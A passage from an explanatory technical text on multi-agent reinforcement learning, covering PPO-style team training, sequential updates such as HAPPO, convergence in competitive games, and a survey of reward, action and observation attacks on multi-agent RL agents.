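Yu and colleagues reached similar conclusions by tuning MAPPO. They recommend a clipping range below 0.2 and at most ten passes over each batch on difficult tasks, whereas tens of passes are common in single-agent control tasks. They suspect that smaller policy changes help by reducing non-stationarity, but they didn't test this separately. They also recommend large batches to reduce variance.

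In another experiment, Sun and colleagues compared clipping the joint ratio with clipping each agent's ratio separately. Joint clipping did better on the maps with 10 and 27 agents, and its lead grew as the clipping range increased. This fits the theory, but both methods used the same numerical range, so joint clipping was stricter. For a team of ten, a joint limit of 1.1 allows each agent a ratio of about 1.01 if all the ratios rise equally. Joint clipping may have done better because it kept the total change smaller. A comparison at equal total change would show whether the joint ratio has any further advantage.

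### When individual improvements conflict

Two small games show what can go wrong when steps are too large. In one, from Kuba and colleagues, two agents each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and share a reward equal to the product of the two numbers. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is initially −0.0625.

Agent 2's number is initially positive on average, so agent 1 raises its mean, while agent 1's number is initially negative on average, so agent 2 lowers its mean. The example's limit allows each mean to move by 1. Either move alone would raise the expected reward to 0.1875, but together they give 0.75 × (−0.75) = −0.5625. If agent 2 instead updates after agent 1, whose mean is now 0.75, it raises its own mean to 1.25 and the expected reward becomes 0.94.

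The conflict depends on step size. If both agents move at once by less than 0.5, the expected reward rises, so simultaneous learning can work in this game. But the limit that makes each agent's step safe on its own doesn't make the combined step safe.

*Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhong, Kuba and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which two agents each choose 0 or 1. The team earns 2 if exactly one agent chooses 1, nothing if both choose 0, and −1 if both choose 1. An agent should choose 1 if its partner chooses 0 more than 60% of the time. If both start by choosing 0 with probability 0.7, and both switch to their best response, they both choose 1 and get the worst possible reward.

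PPO wouldn't let them switch completely. Suppose each agent knows the exact average advantage of its own actions and uses a clipping range of 0.2. Samples of action 1 stop contributing once its probability has risen from 0.3 to 0.36. Samples of action 0 continue to lower that action's probability from 0.7 until it reaches 0.56, which raises the probability of action 1 to 0.44. The table shows what happens when both agents move until clipping removes the incentive to go further.

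| Updates | Probability of action 1, simultaneous | Team return | Probability of action 1, one after the other | Team return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.75 | 0.30 and 0.30 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.44 and 0.44 | 0.79 | 0.44 and 0.16 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.77 | 0.55 and 0 | 1.10 |

The second simultaneous update lowers the return, so PPO doesn't guarantee improvement here even without sampling noise. The return still stays close to 0.8, the best that two identical policies can achieve. With sampled play, small differences between the agents would tend to grow until one specialised in action 1 and the other in action 0, which gives a return of 2.

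If the agents shared one policy and received the same input, they could never specialise in this way. Kuba and colleagues show that this restriction can make the team's best result exponentially worse as agents are added. In their example, the team earns a reward of 1 only if one fixed half of the agents all choose 0 and the other half all choose 1, or the reverse. With ten agents, the best shared policy succeeds about 0.2% of the time. Adding each agent's identity to its input removes this limit, but Zhong and colleagues report that agents with different abilities or goals can still interfere with one another's learning.

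### Updating one agent at a time

Kuba and colleagues avoid these conflicts by letting the agents update in turn. Their guarantee uses the advantage decomposition, which splits the team's advantage into one term per agent, and has this form:

η(new) ≥ η(old) + Σᵢ ( Lᵢ − C Dᵢ )

Lᵢ is the surrogate gain from agent i's update, calculated with the new policies of the agents before it and the old policies of those after it. Dᵢ is the KL divergence between agent i's old and new policies in the state where they differ most. C is the constant from the single-agent bound.

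An agent can always make its own term zero by keeping its old policy, which gives Lᵢ = 0 and Dᵢ = 0. If it chooses the policy that maximises the term, the term therefore can't be negative. The same is true of every agent after it, so the team's return never falls. The return can also rise, because for small policy changes the KL divergence shrinks with the square of the change, while the gain shrinks only in proportion to it.

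Kuba and colleagues also prove that the policies approach Nash equilibria if the agents update in a random order and every order is possible. But an equilibrium may be a poor outcome for the team, as when two partners both settle on B although both choosing A would give them a higher reward.

The proof requires exact advantages and a full solution to each agent's optimisation problem. It also assumes that every agent sees the full state, which Zhong and colleagues adopt because the general problem with partial observations is intractable. Kuba and colleagues therefore developed two practical approximations: heterogeneous-agent trust region policy optimisation (HATRPO), which limits the average KL divergence, and heterogeneous-agent PPO (HAPPO), which uses clipping. HAPPO works as follows:

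1. All agents play with their current policies and collect one batch.
2. A single critic helps estimate the advantage of each joint action in the batch.
3. The algorithm puts the agents in a random order.
4. The first agent makes an ordinary PPO update with these advantages.
5. The algorithm multiplies each advantage by the first agent's new probability ratio for the action it took, and passes the result to the next agent.
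6. Each later agent does the same, so the weights accumulate the ratios of all the agents before it.

In the two-action game, this reweighting lets the second agent account for its partner now choosing 1 more often, without any new play. *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* extends the theory to a wider family of update rules.

Like the original proof, the main theorem of *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* (2022) covers agents that solve each optimisation step exactly, which neural networks trained on samples don't do.

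### What the sequence costs and gains

Updating the agents one at a time requires no extra interaction with the environment, but it makes the update phase longer as the team grows. Zhong and colleagues measured the added computation and concluded that it needn't be a concern.

The accumulated ratios may be a more serious problem. HAPPO clips the current agent's ratio but not the product of the earlier agents' ratios. If each earlier ratio is 1.2, the fifth agent's weights include a factor of 2.07 and the tenth agent's a factor of 5.16. A few samples can then dominate a late agent's update and increase its variance. The random update order spreads this added variance across the team but doesn't remove it.

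Kuba and colleagues tested HATRPO and HAPPO on the simulated robots of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Both outperformed IPPO and MAPPO, and HATRPO's lead grew with the number of agents. HATRPO also beat HAPPO on almost every task, which the researchers attribute to its stricter limit on policy change.

IPPO and MAPPO shared parameters in these tests while the new sequential methods gave every agent its own policy, so the results don't isolate the benefit of updating in turn. Separate policies alone could help when one agent controls a leg and another an arm. Zhong and colleagues later compared the methods on six benchmarks and found a similar pattern. The sequential methods generally did better in teams of dissimilar agents, and their lead grew as the agents became more different. On StarCraft, where most agents are alike, their win rates were comparable or better. Zhong and colleagues also removed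 individual components of their methods and report that the new components were crucial for learning the best cooperation.

More recently, Hu and Xia extended the sequential approach to teams whose objective is a high average reward with little variation, and tested it on energy management in connected microgrids. Their policy-iteration algorithm never makes the objective worse, but the point where it stops is a Nash equilibrium only under further conditions. *SeeUPO* (2026) obtains a stronger result in a narrower setting, where agents act in a fixed order and there are no state transitions. If the agents update in reverse order, each one can respond to the new policies of those who act after it, and the team reaches the best joint policy rather than just an equilibrium.

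## Does PPO reach an equilibrium when agents compete?

In one of the team games above, two agents shared a reward equal to the product of their numbers, x and y, and simultaneous updates raised it as long as the steps were small. Suppose the agents now compete, with one choosing x to minimise xy and the other choosing y to maximise it. Simultaneous updates then fail to reach the equilibrium, however small the steps are.

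### Why gradient steps go in circles

The equilibrium is x = y = 0, where neither agent can change the product by moving alone. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so simultaneous gradient steps of size h give

new x = x − hy

new y = y + hx

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

(new x)² + (new y)² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²)

Every step therefore takes the agents further from the equilibrium, wherever they start. With h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% per step and doubles in about 70 steps, or slightly more than one lap around the equilibrium. Reducing h to 0.01 only slows this growth, so that doubling takes about 6,900 steps.

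This is the game of matching pennies in another form. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins 1 from the other if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. If x and y are each player's probability of heads minus its probability of tails, the matching player's average payoff is xy. When one player shows heads too often, the opponent learns to exploit this, so the player shifts towards tails and overshoots. Probabilities must stay between 0 and 1, so the spiral stops growing when it reaches those limits, but the players keep circling. A clip like PPO's shortens the steps without changing their direction, so it can slow the spiral but not reverse it.

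Updating in turn, which guaranteed improvement in a team, doesn't bring competing agents to the equilibrium either. If the y-player responds to the new x instead of the old one, x² + y² − hxy stays constant, so the agents circle the equilibrium at roughly the same distance forever.

### Averaging over time

The agents keep circling, but their average position can still approach the equilibrium. When they update in turn, each update changes y by h times the latest x, so the sum of all the x values so far equals the total change in y divided by h. If the agents start at x = 1 and y = 0, y stays between about −1 and 1. With h = 0.1, the sum therefore stays between about −10 and 10, and the average of x over 1,000 updates is within about 0.01 of zero. The average of y shrinks in a similar way.

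The general version of this argument uses regret, which is how much more a player would have earned over all rounds by using the best single policy in hindsight. Liu and colleagues state the standard result for two-player zero-sum games. If both players switch to their average policies after T rounds, the amounts they could gain by deviating add up to (R₁ + R₂)/T, where R₁ and R₂ are their regrets. The average policies therefore approach an equilibrium if regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

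Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR) keeps regret low by treating each information set as a separate small problem. Fictitious play is an older method in which each player uses a best response to the average of the opponent's past policies. If both players start with rock in rock-paper-scissors, they switch to paper and keep playing it until it makes up so much of their past play that scissors becomes the better response. They never stop switching, but the overall proportions of rock, paper and scissors each approach a third.

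Double oracle keeps a list of policies and finds an equilibrium of the smaller game in which players may choose only from that list. It then adds a best response to that equilibrium and repeats. In rock-paper-scissors, if the list starts with rock, it adds paper, then scissors, and has solved the game. In larger games, building a sufficient list can take a very long time.

CFR usually converges faster than either. Rudolph and colleagues ran exact versions of CFR and fictitious play on four board games with hidden moves. After 512 rounds, fictitious play was still 7 to 18 times as exploitable as CFR in three of the games, and both had essentially found an equilibrium in the fourth.

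These averages are hard to obtain with neural networks. Averaging the parameters doesn't work, as noted earlier, and neither does averaging the action probabilities at each decision. Suppose policy A always enters a room and turns left, while policy B never enters but would turn right if it did. A player who picks A or B at random before each game always turns left once inside, but a policy that averaged their action probabilities would turn left only half the time. Best-response methods also have to solve a full reinforcement learning problem in every round.

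### Learning at different speeds

Other methods try to make the policies themselves converge, without averaging. *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich, 2021) does this by giving one player a much larger step size than the other. The faster player can then find a near-best response to each of the slower player's policies, so the slower player learns to do well against a worst-case opponent.

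In the product game, suppose x and y must stay between −1 and 1, and the y-player's steps are 10,000 times larger than the x-player's. Then x ends up within about 0.01 of the equilibrium, while y keeps swinging between −1 and 1. This makes the slow x-player almost impossible to exploit, but the fast y-player can still be exploited.

Daskalakis and colleagues' theorem covers two-player zero-sum Markov games with finitely many states, in which both players see the state but not each other's actions. It guarantees a near-equilibrium policy only for the player that learns more slowly, and only on average over the training run. A policy picked at random from the run has a small expected error, but the final policy may be poor. Training twice, with the roles swapped the second time, can give good policies for both sides.

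The players also have to agree in advance who will be slow. Under the theorem, reducing the error by a factor of ten means shrinking the slow player's steps relative to the fast player's by a further factor of about 30,000. Daskalakis and colleagues didn't try to optimise these rates, and they expect that better ones are possible.

### Looking ahead

The extragradient method lets both players use the same step size. Each player takes a trial step and computes its gradient at the point the two trial steps reach. It then applies that gradient from its original position. In the product game, each update multiplies the squared distance by 1 − h² + h⁴ instead of 1 + h². With h = 0.1, the squared distance halves in about 70 steps instead of doubling. Optimistic methods achieve a similar effect by using recent gradients to predict the next one.

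Daskalakis and colleagues found that extragradient also converged in their experiments on small Markov games, but the condition usually used to prove convergence does not hold even in games with one state. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Cen, Chi and colleagues, 2022) proves that the players' latest policies approach an equilibrium when both use a method that combines optimism with an entropy bonus. However, the proof requires exact values and a game small enough to store in a table.

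The players approach the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which the entropy bonus counts towards each player's payoff. At that equilibrium, each player chooses better actions more often but still sometimes chooses the others. If the bonus is small enough, the equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

### Pulling the policy towards a reference

The entropy bonus can also stop the circling without optimism. In the product game, let each player pay a penalty for moving away from zero, so that the x-player minimises xy + τx²/2 and the y-player maximises xy − τy²/2. In matching pennies, an entropy bonus of weight τ has almost exactly this effect near the equilibrium. Each simultaneous step now multiplies the squared distance by

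(1 − hτ)² + h²

The agents get closer only if this is below 1, which requires h to be less than about 2τ.

| Step size h | Penalty weight τ | Change in squared distance per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | +1.0% | Spirals outwards |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | +0.8% | Spirals outwards |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −1.0% | Spirals inwards |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.01% | Spirals inwards, slowly |

A weak penalty therefore helps only if the steps are also small. Cen and colleagues describe the same trade-off in more general matrix games, where regularised methods don't need optimism if they use smaller steps.

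The penalty introduces an error when the equilibrium isn't at the reference point. Suppose the payoff is (x − 0.5)(y − 0.5), which moves the equilibrium to x = y = 0.5, while the penalty still pulls towards zero. With τ = 0.1, the players settle near x = 0.54 and y = 0.45, about 0.07 from the equilibrium. Reducing τ shrinks this error but requires smaller steps. Alternatively, the players can use the point where they settled as the new reference and repeat. In this game, each change of reference cuts the remaining distance about tenfold.

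Two methods designed for games with hidden information use these ideas. Magnetic mirror descent (MMD), which Samuel Sokota and colleagues introduced, chooses as its next policy the π that maximises

average action value under π − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, current policy)

KL measures how far apart two policies are. The reference policy ρ is the "magnet", α sets the strength of its pull, and η sets the step size. If the magnet is uniform, the middle term acts like an entropy bonus. R-NaD (regularised Nash dynamics) changes the rewards to penalise players for departing from a reference network, and updates that network from time to time. It was the basis of a strong program for the board game Stratego.

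The theoretical results differ in which games they cover and which policies they guarantee. All of those below are for two-player zero-sum games.

| Method | Games and conditions | What approaches an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| CFR | Extensive-form games | Both players' average policies |
| Fictitious play | Exact best responses | Both players' average policies |
| Double oracle | Exact best responses | A mixture of the policies on the list |
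| Two speeds | Markov games with a visible state | The slow player's policies, on average over the run |
| Optimism with an entropy bonus | Markov games with a visible state and exact values | Both players' latest policies |
| MMD | Extensive-form games with exact counterfactual values | Both players' latest policies, for the regularised game |
| R-NaD | Hidden-information games, in an idealised version of the method | Both players' latest policies |
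| Liu and colleagues' method | Extensive-form games with sampled play | At least one pair of policies from the run, for the regularised game |

Liu and colleagues therefore get a weaker form of convergence than MMD does, but from the kind of data PPO uses. None of these results covers PPO with a neural network. *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Fan and Farina, 2026) confirms that no general convergence theorem exists for that case, so convergence has to be tested experimentally.

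### Testing PPO in five larger games

Rudolph and colleagues noticed that PPO already does the same three things as MMD's formula: it raises the expected return, keeps the policy random and limits the size of each update. They therefore hypothesised that PPO and similar policy-gradient methods, if well tuned, would do at least as well as deep learning methods based on fictitious play, double oracle or CFR.

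Earlier studies couldn't settle this because they mostly measured exploitability in tiny games, such as Leduc hold'em, a form of poker with 936 information states. In larger games, researchers usually had programs play each other, which can give misleading results. Rudolph and colleagues wrote software that computes exact exploitability in under two minutes for five games with millions of information states.

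| Game | Information states | First player's average result at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Liar's dice | 15.7 million | 0.02 |
| Phantom tic-tac-toe | 6.0 million | 0.67 |
| Abrupt phantom tic-tac-toe | 23.3 million | 0.55 |
| Dark hex | 6.1 million | 1.00 |
| Abrupt dark hex | 27.3 million | 0.38 |

In liar's dice, each player secretly rolls two five-sided dice, and the players take turns making higher claims about all four dice until one challenges the other. The other games are tic-tac-toe and a 3 × 3 version of the connection game Hex, both played with the opponent's moves hidden. A player who tries an occupied cell may choose another, except in the "abrupt" versions, where they lose the turn.

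They compared seven algorithms. Three represented established families, with neural fictitious self-play (NFSP) for fictitious play, policy-space response oracles (PSRO) for double oracle, and ESCHER for CFR. The other four were R-NaD, PPO, MMD and phasic policy gradient (PPG), a variant of PPO that trains its critic partly in separate phases.

The researchers tried 50 settings of each algorithm, or 350 in total, in all five games with three random seeds. They then reran the best five settings for each combination of algorithm and game with ten new seeds, so that a lucky run in the tuning stage couldn't inflate the final result. The two stages took 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each and over 345,000 hours of processor time.

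PPO, PPG and MMD had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. NFSP and R-NaD matched them in a few cases but usually did worse. PSRO did poorly apart from occasional successes in dark hex, and ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Matches between the trained programs gave a similar ranking.

The amount of entropy regularisation made a large difference. On average, the policy-gradient methods did best with an entropy weight between 0.05 and 0.2, while seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. The weight isn't directly comparable with τ in the product game, but in both cases the players keep circling when regularisation is too weak. The gap between the defaults and the best range supports the researchers' suggestion that bad settings gave PPO its poor reputation in these games.

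### How far the comparison goes

A method can outperform other deep learning methods and still be far from equilibrium. When Rudolph and colleagues checked their version of MMD against earlier results, they estimated its exploitability after 10 million steps at about 0.14 in phantom tic-tac-toe and 0.20 in abrupt dark hex. A win is worth 1, so a worst-case opponent would still have a clear advantage. An improved version of CFR that stores the whole game in a table reached about 0.001 or less in both games. PPO performed about as well as MMD, so it is also well short of equilibrium after this much training.

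Rudolph and colleagues say they haven't established their hypothesis. Four of their five games are similar to each other. They tested only one method from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist, especially of PSRO. Good settings for the rival methods may lie outside the range they searched. Preliminary experiments also suggested that all the algorithms would keep improving after 10 million steps.

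Some details of the setup also favoured the policy-gradient methods. These methods started from an entropy weight of 0.05, taken from earlier work on MMD, whereas many of NFSP's starting values came from an example for Leduc hold'em. The starting point mattered because the search changed most settings by no more than a factor of eight. NFSP and PSRO also used deep Q-learning to find their best responses, so their poor results may partly reflect that choice. Giving PSRO much longer to train each best response didn't help.

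The MMD in this experiment was PPO with one extra term, so the close match between the two is less surprising. Dark hex provides little evidence about circling, because the first player has a fixed strategy that always wins and doesn't need to randomise. The other four games are better evidence. Sokota, who developed MMD, is also an author of the study, but the code and all the settings are public, so others can check the comparison.

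### Follow-up studies

Fan and Farina repeated part of the comparison on liar's dice and the two abrupt games. Their tuned versions of PPO, PPG and MMD did better than the ones Rudolph and colleagues had reported. They improved PPO further by changing how it estimates advantages.

Their change deals with noise that doesn't go away in competition. In matching pennies, suppose player 2 picks heads or tails with equal probability, which is its equilibrium policy. Both of player 1's actions then have an advantage of exactly 0. But even with a perfect critic, the usual advantage estimate with λ = 1 is +1 or −1, depending on what player 2 chose. For a single agent, this noise tends to fade as the policy becomes more certain, but equilibrium policies often stay random.

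Fan and Farina use a critic that takes the hidden information as input and estimates the value of each action, so they can subtract the effect of luck in later choices. With a perfect critic, the estimate in this example is always 0. Their method keeps PPO's clipped objective, and in the three games its exploitability was more than 15% lower than that of the best tuned alternative.

Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026) found in *EMAgnet* that the ordinary entropy bonus, which rewards random moves, does badly in one version of rock, paper, scissors. Players must walk across a small grid to the square for their choice, and they forfeit if they don't reach one in time. Most sequences of moves end in a forfeit, so the bonus encourages players to lose. If the bonus shrinks during training, it may be too weak to keep players mixing their choices by the time they can reach the squares reliably.

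Their solution replaces the uniform reference policy with a moving magnet, a network whose weights are a running average of the player's own past weights. As the player learns to avoid forfeits, the magnet stops pulling it towards them. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, this method converged within 2 million steps, while PPO with a steadily shrinking entropy bonus made no progress for about 7 million. The advantage was smaller or absent in ordinary versions of the games, and all the games were small. Rudolph and colleagues also tested a slightly different version of PPO, with a constant entropy weight.

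*Does a Toehold Make a Bidder Bolder?* (2026), a study from outside this line of work, got more mixed results when it tested several methods on a takeover auction with about 6,655 states. PPG reached an exploitability of 0.0007 and PPO 0.031, while NFSP didn't converge within the same budget. PPO's results varied a lot across five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.029.

These scores are for policies averaged over the last part of training, which is possible in a game this small. *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?* (2026) averages policies the same way and argues that this is needed because the latest policy in policy-gradient training always circles the equilibrium. The latest policy does circle under the plain gradient in the product game, but a strong enough penalty stops the circling.

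Methods based on CFR have also improved. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2025) introduces two new versions and compares them with NFSP and four other methods, but not with PPO. We therefore can't tell from Rudolph and colleagues' comparison how PPO would do against the best current version of CFR.

PPO does not always need replacing in competitive games. Plain self-play with little or no entropy bonus can cycle through strategies indefinitely, but in the five games that Rudolph and colleagues tested, PPO with a larger bonus did at least as well as the usual replacements. Later improvements have mostly changed PPO's advantage estimates or its reference policy and kept the rest of the algorithm. Two of these follow-ups share an author with the original study, so a large comparison by an independent group would still be valuable. For games small enough to store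 in a table, exact CFR remains much more accurate.

### More players and mixed interests

Outside two-player zero-sum games, the guarantees are weaker. With any number of players, if every player's average regret shrinks to zero, their joint play, averaged over time, approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. But the players' actions can be correlated in that average, so their separate average policies may not form a Nash equilibrium. Daskalakis and colleagues expect that extending their results to such games would require a weaker goal than Nash equilibrium. They also cite a proof that independent policy-gradient learners can fail to converge in some games with mixed interests, even when they start close to an equilibrium.

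In some of these games, the main problem is that gradient steps move away from an equilibrium rather than circling it. In the two-robot delivery game, each robot taking the corridor 92.1% of the time is an equilibrium. If robot 2 takes it slightly more often, robot 1 does better with the detour, and as robot 1 switches to the detour, the corridor becomes even more attractive to robot 2. Gradient steps therefore lead towards one robot taking the corridor and the other the detour. Which robot gets the corridor depends on their initial policies and on chance.

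With three players, the evidence comes mainly from matches. Fan and Farina trained their version of PPO on Dou Dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. The resulting program beat PerfectDou, the previous best program, which was trained with multi-agent PPO. But this doesn't show how it would fare against an opponent trained to beat it. Also, with three players, even an exact Nash equilibrium doesn't protect a player if the other two change their policies together.

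## Do attacks built for one agent work against several?

The agents in the previous sections saw the real state, took the actions they chose and received the rewards they had earned. An attacker can change what an agent observes, replace its actions or alter its rewards. If the agents communicate, the attacker can also alter their messages. Researchers call this tampering poisoning when it affects what an agent learns from. An attacker can also start tampering after training, when the policy no longer changes.

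### What single-agent attacks assume

Attacks designed for a single agent usually rely on three assumptions. The environment stays fixed apart from the attacker's changes, there is only one victim, and the victim's own value estimates show how much harm an action would do. An attacker who trusts those estimates can simply steer the victim towards the action it values least. Whether the assumptions hold depends on the setting:

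| Setting | Fixed environment? | One victim? | Do the victim's values measure the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with its own reward; the others are frozen | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they are accurate |
| A trained team with a shared reward | Yes | No, the attacker has to choose | Only while teammates act as usual |
| A contest in which the opponent is still learning | No | Yes | Only until the opponent adapts |
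| A team that is still learning | No | No | Only until teammates adapt |

The last column matters even in very simple games. In the matching game, the two agents earn 1 whenever they choose the same action. Suppose they both see a light and have learned to choose A when it is red and B when it is green, so they always match. If an attacker swaps the colours that one agent sees, they never match and earn nothing. If the attacker swaps the colours for both, they still match every time and lose nothing. Each agent's value estimates give the wrong action a value of 0 in both cases, because they were learned while the partner saw the real colour.

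### What poisoning costs when the partner learns

Suppose two agents each earn 1 if both play A, 0.6 if both play B, and nothing otherwise. They have learned to play A, but an attacker wants them to play B, so it adds a bonus to agent 1's reward whenever agent 1 plays B.

If agent 2 plays A with probability p, then A is worth p to agent 1 and B is worth 0.6(1 − p). The bonus has to exceed the difference, 1.6p − 0.6.

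| Probability that agent 2 plays A | Value of A to agent 1 | Value of B to agent 1 | Bonus needed on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | more than 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.15 | more than 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | more than 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.45 | none |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | none |

If agent 2 always played A, the attacker would have to give agent 1 a bonus of more than 1 in every round for as long as it wanted agent 1 to play B. But if agent 2 is learning, then once agent 1 switches to B, agent 2 earns nothing from A and 0.6 from B, so it learns to play B without a bonus. After that, neither agent gains by switching back to A on its own, and the attacker can stop giving the bonus.

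The attacker's total payment depends on how quickly agent 2 learns. Suppose agent 2 starts with estimates of 1 for A and 0 for B, and after each try moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received. It then needs ten tries of each action before its estimate for B overtakes the one for A. If it tries both equally often, the attacker pays slightly more than 1 in each of about 20 rounds. With steps of one hundredth, the attacker has to pay for about 196 rounds. If the attacker stops too early, agent 1 goes back to A and the money is wasted.

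Treating the partner as fixed can also lead to an underestimate of the bonuses an attack needs. Suppose the attacker wants agent 1 to stay on A while agent 2 moves to B. A bonus of just over 1 per round is enough to move agent 2. But agent 1 then earns nothing from A and could earn 0.6 by following agent 2 to B, so keeping it on A takes another 0.6 per round. The attacker has to keep giving both bonuses indefinitely, because both agents would leave the target as soon as the bonuses stopped.

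### Changing only actions or only rewards

*Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Lai, 2023) studies an attacker who sits between the agents and their environment. The attacker can change any agent's action before it reaches the environment and any reward before it reaches the agent. The attack succeeds if the share of rounds in which the agents depart from the attacker's target shrinks over time. It is also efficient if the average tampering per round shrinks towards zero.

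An efficient attacker has to leave agents alone when they follow the target policy and make every departure from it look worse, rather than keep adding to their rewards for complying. Liu and Lai prove that for some games and target policies, neither an attacker who can change only actions nor one who can change only rewards can do this. Their proofs rely on cases where the target policy is the worst option for some agent unless the attacker interferes with it.

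A variation on the last example shows both limits. The target is again for agent 1 to play A and agent 2 to play B, but a mismatch now gives each agent a reward of 0.1. Each agent then receives a second reward without making another choice. If both agents followed the target, the second reward is 1 in 10% of rounds and 0.1 in the rest, which averages 0.19. If either agent departed from the target, it is always 1. Following the target therefore gives each agent an average total reward of 0.1 + 0.19 = 0.29.

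| What the attacker can change | Value of following the target | Lowest value it can give to departing |
|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Rewards only, kept between 0 and 1 | 0.29 | 1.00 |
| Both | 0.29 | 0.19 |

With actions alone, the worst outcome the attacker can substitute is the target itself, so a departing agent loses nothing. With rewards alone, the attacker can cut the departing agent's first payment to 0, but the agent still receives the second payment of 1. Cutting that as well would mean cutting it in the 10% of rounds in which compliant agents receive it, so the tampering would never die out. (Liu and Lai's theorems cover attackers whose changes depend only on the current situation, not on how the agents got there.)

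The mixed attack tampers with both actions and rewards. When an agent departs from the target action, the attacker substitutes the target action and sets the agent's immediate reward to 0. The environment then behaves as if the agent had complied, so the agent loses 0.1 in reward and gains nothing by departing.

Liu and Lai prove that, under this attack, each agent's best response is the target action whatever the others do, as long as the target always gives every agent a positive reward. The attack works by giving each agent a separate problem with an obvious answer, so the attacker doesn't have to account for how the agents' learning interacts.

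The amount of tampering this takes depends on the agents' regret. If no agent's regret exceeds R(T) after T steps, the expected total is at most

2m × R(T) / R_min

where m is the number of agents and R_min is the smallest reward that the target pays any of them. With two agents, an R_min of 0.1 and regret of √T, the limit is 0.4 per step after 10,000 steps and 0.04 after a million. The better the agents are at learning, the sooner they settle on the target and the less the attack costs.

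The attacker doesn't need to know the game or the agents' algorithm. If it doesn't know which target would serve it best, it can explore in an early phase by controlling every action. Liu and Lai show that, against one learning method with a regret guarantee, total tampering still grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

Both limits apply only under certain conditions. If the attacker can push rewards outside their normal range, changing rewards alone always works, although such rewards are easy to detect. Changing actions alone works if some joint action leaves every agent worse off than the target does. A two-player zero-sum game can never meet this condition, but the attack may still work there because the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Liu and Lai also cite earlier work on similar limits for single agents, but having several agents makes the attacker's task harder because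 the target has to be attractive to all of them at once.

It is also unclear how far the theory applies to PPO. The cost limit assumes that the agents' regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, and PPO with neural networks has no such guarantee.

### False equilibria

During the mixed attack, the agents see a game whose only equilibrium is the attacker's target. In the real game, either agent in the example could gain by deviating from that target. The target is therefore a false equilibrium, and it lasts only while the attacker is ready to punish deviations.

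If the agents learn from a fixed set of recorded games, the attacker needs to alter the records only once, because no new experience will contradict them. Liu and Lai cite earlier work on poisoning recorded rewards in this way. They also cite work on redesigning a game's rewards so that players often choose a given combination of actions, while keeping the total change to the rewards small.

Suppose the records cover 100 rounds of the game that pays 1, 0.6 or nothing, with 25 rounds of each combination of actions and a separate entry for each agent's reward. The attacker again wants agent 1 to play A and agent 2 to play B. When agent 2 plays B, agent 1 earns 0.6 more from B than from A, so the attacker has to reverse that gap across 25 rounds. When agent 1 plays A, agent 2 earns 1 more from A than from B, and the attacker has to reverse that gap across another 25. The remaining comparisons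 already favour the target actions. A total change of just over 25 × 1.6 = 40 therefore makes A look best for agent 1 and B look best for agent 2, whatever the other agent does.

The total change an attacker must make also depends on the records. If they contained only five rounds of the target combination, the attacker could change mainly those rounds, and the changes would total just over 8. However, a learner that treats averages from so few rounds as unreliable would be harder to fool.

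When the agents act on this lesson, both receive no reward. If they keep learning from real play, at least one of them will switch to another action. Poisoning that leads both agents to B would last longer, because matching on B is an equilibrium of the real game, even though it gives a lower reward than matching on A. An attacker who can tamper only during training therefore does better to steer the agents towards a bad equilibrium that already exists than to invent a false one.

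### Disturbing one member of a trained team

When training ends and the policies stop changing, the attacker faces an ordinary MDP. This removes the main obstacle to using single-agent methods.

*SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey that later appeared in *ACM Computing Surveys*, reviews 57 papers on attacks against trained agents and defences against those attacks. It sorts the attacks by what the attacker uses: observations, actions, messages between agents, malicious messages of its own, or ordinary moves in the environment (covered in the next section). Earlier classifications had no category for attacks on communication. The 2023 version lists seven attacks on actions, all of which model the victim's problem as an MDP or a close variant, so they provide little evidence about teams.

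Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) describe *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* as the first study of attacks on cooperative teams. They trained a team of five StarCraft units with QMIX, which splits the team's value among its agents. The attacker could alter the observations of only one unit.

They give three reasons why existing attacks didn't apply directly. The only one specific to teams is that QMIX learns the team's value on the assumption that every agent chooses its best action, so its estimates are unreliable when an agent doesn't. The other two are that making an agent choose a wrong action doesn't necessarily reduce the reward, and that each agent observes 96 numbers rather than an image, which gives an attacker fewer values to change slightly.

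Their attack first trains a policy for the victim that makes the team's reward as low as possible. It then alters the victim's observations so that the victim's own network chooses the actions this policy would take. The alterations total 8.3 on average, summed over 96 inputs that each range from −1 to 1. The team's win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%, and its average reward from 20 to 9.4.

### How much did the team-specific part add?

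Lin and colleagues also measured how much damage the victim could do if the attacker controlled its actions directly. They ran 500 games with each rule for choosing those actions.

| How the victim's actions are chosen | Team's average reward | Team's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normal policy | 20.0 | 99.8% |
| At random | 11.1 | 3.4% |
| Lowest team value, as estimated by QMIX | 10.6 | 1.4% |
| Lowest value by the victim's own estimate | 10.5 | 1.0% |
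| Policy trained to minimise the team's reward | 9.4 | 0% |

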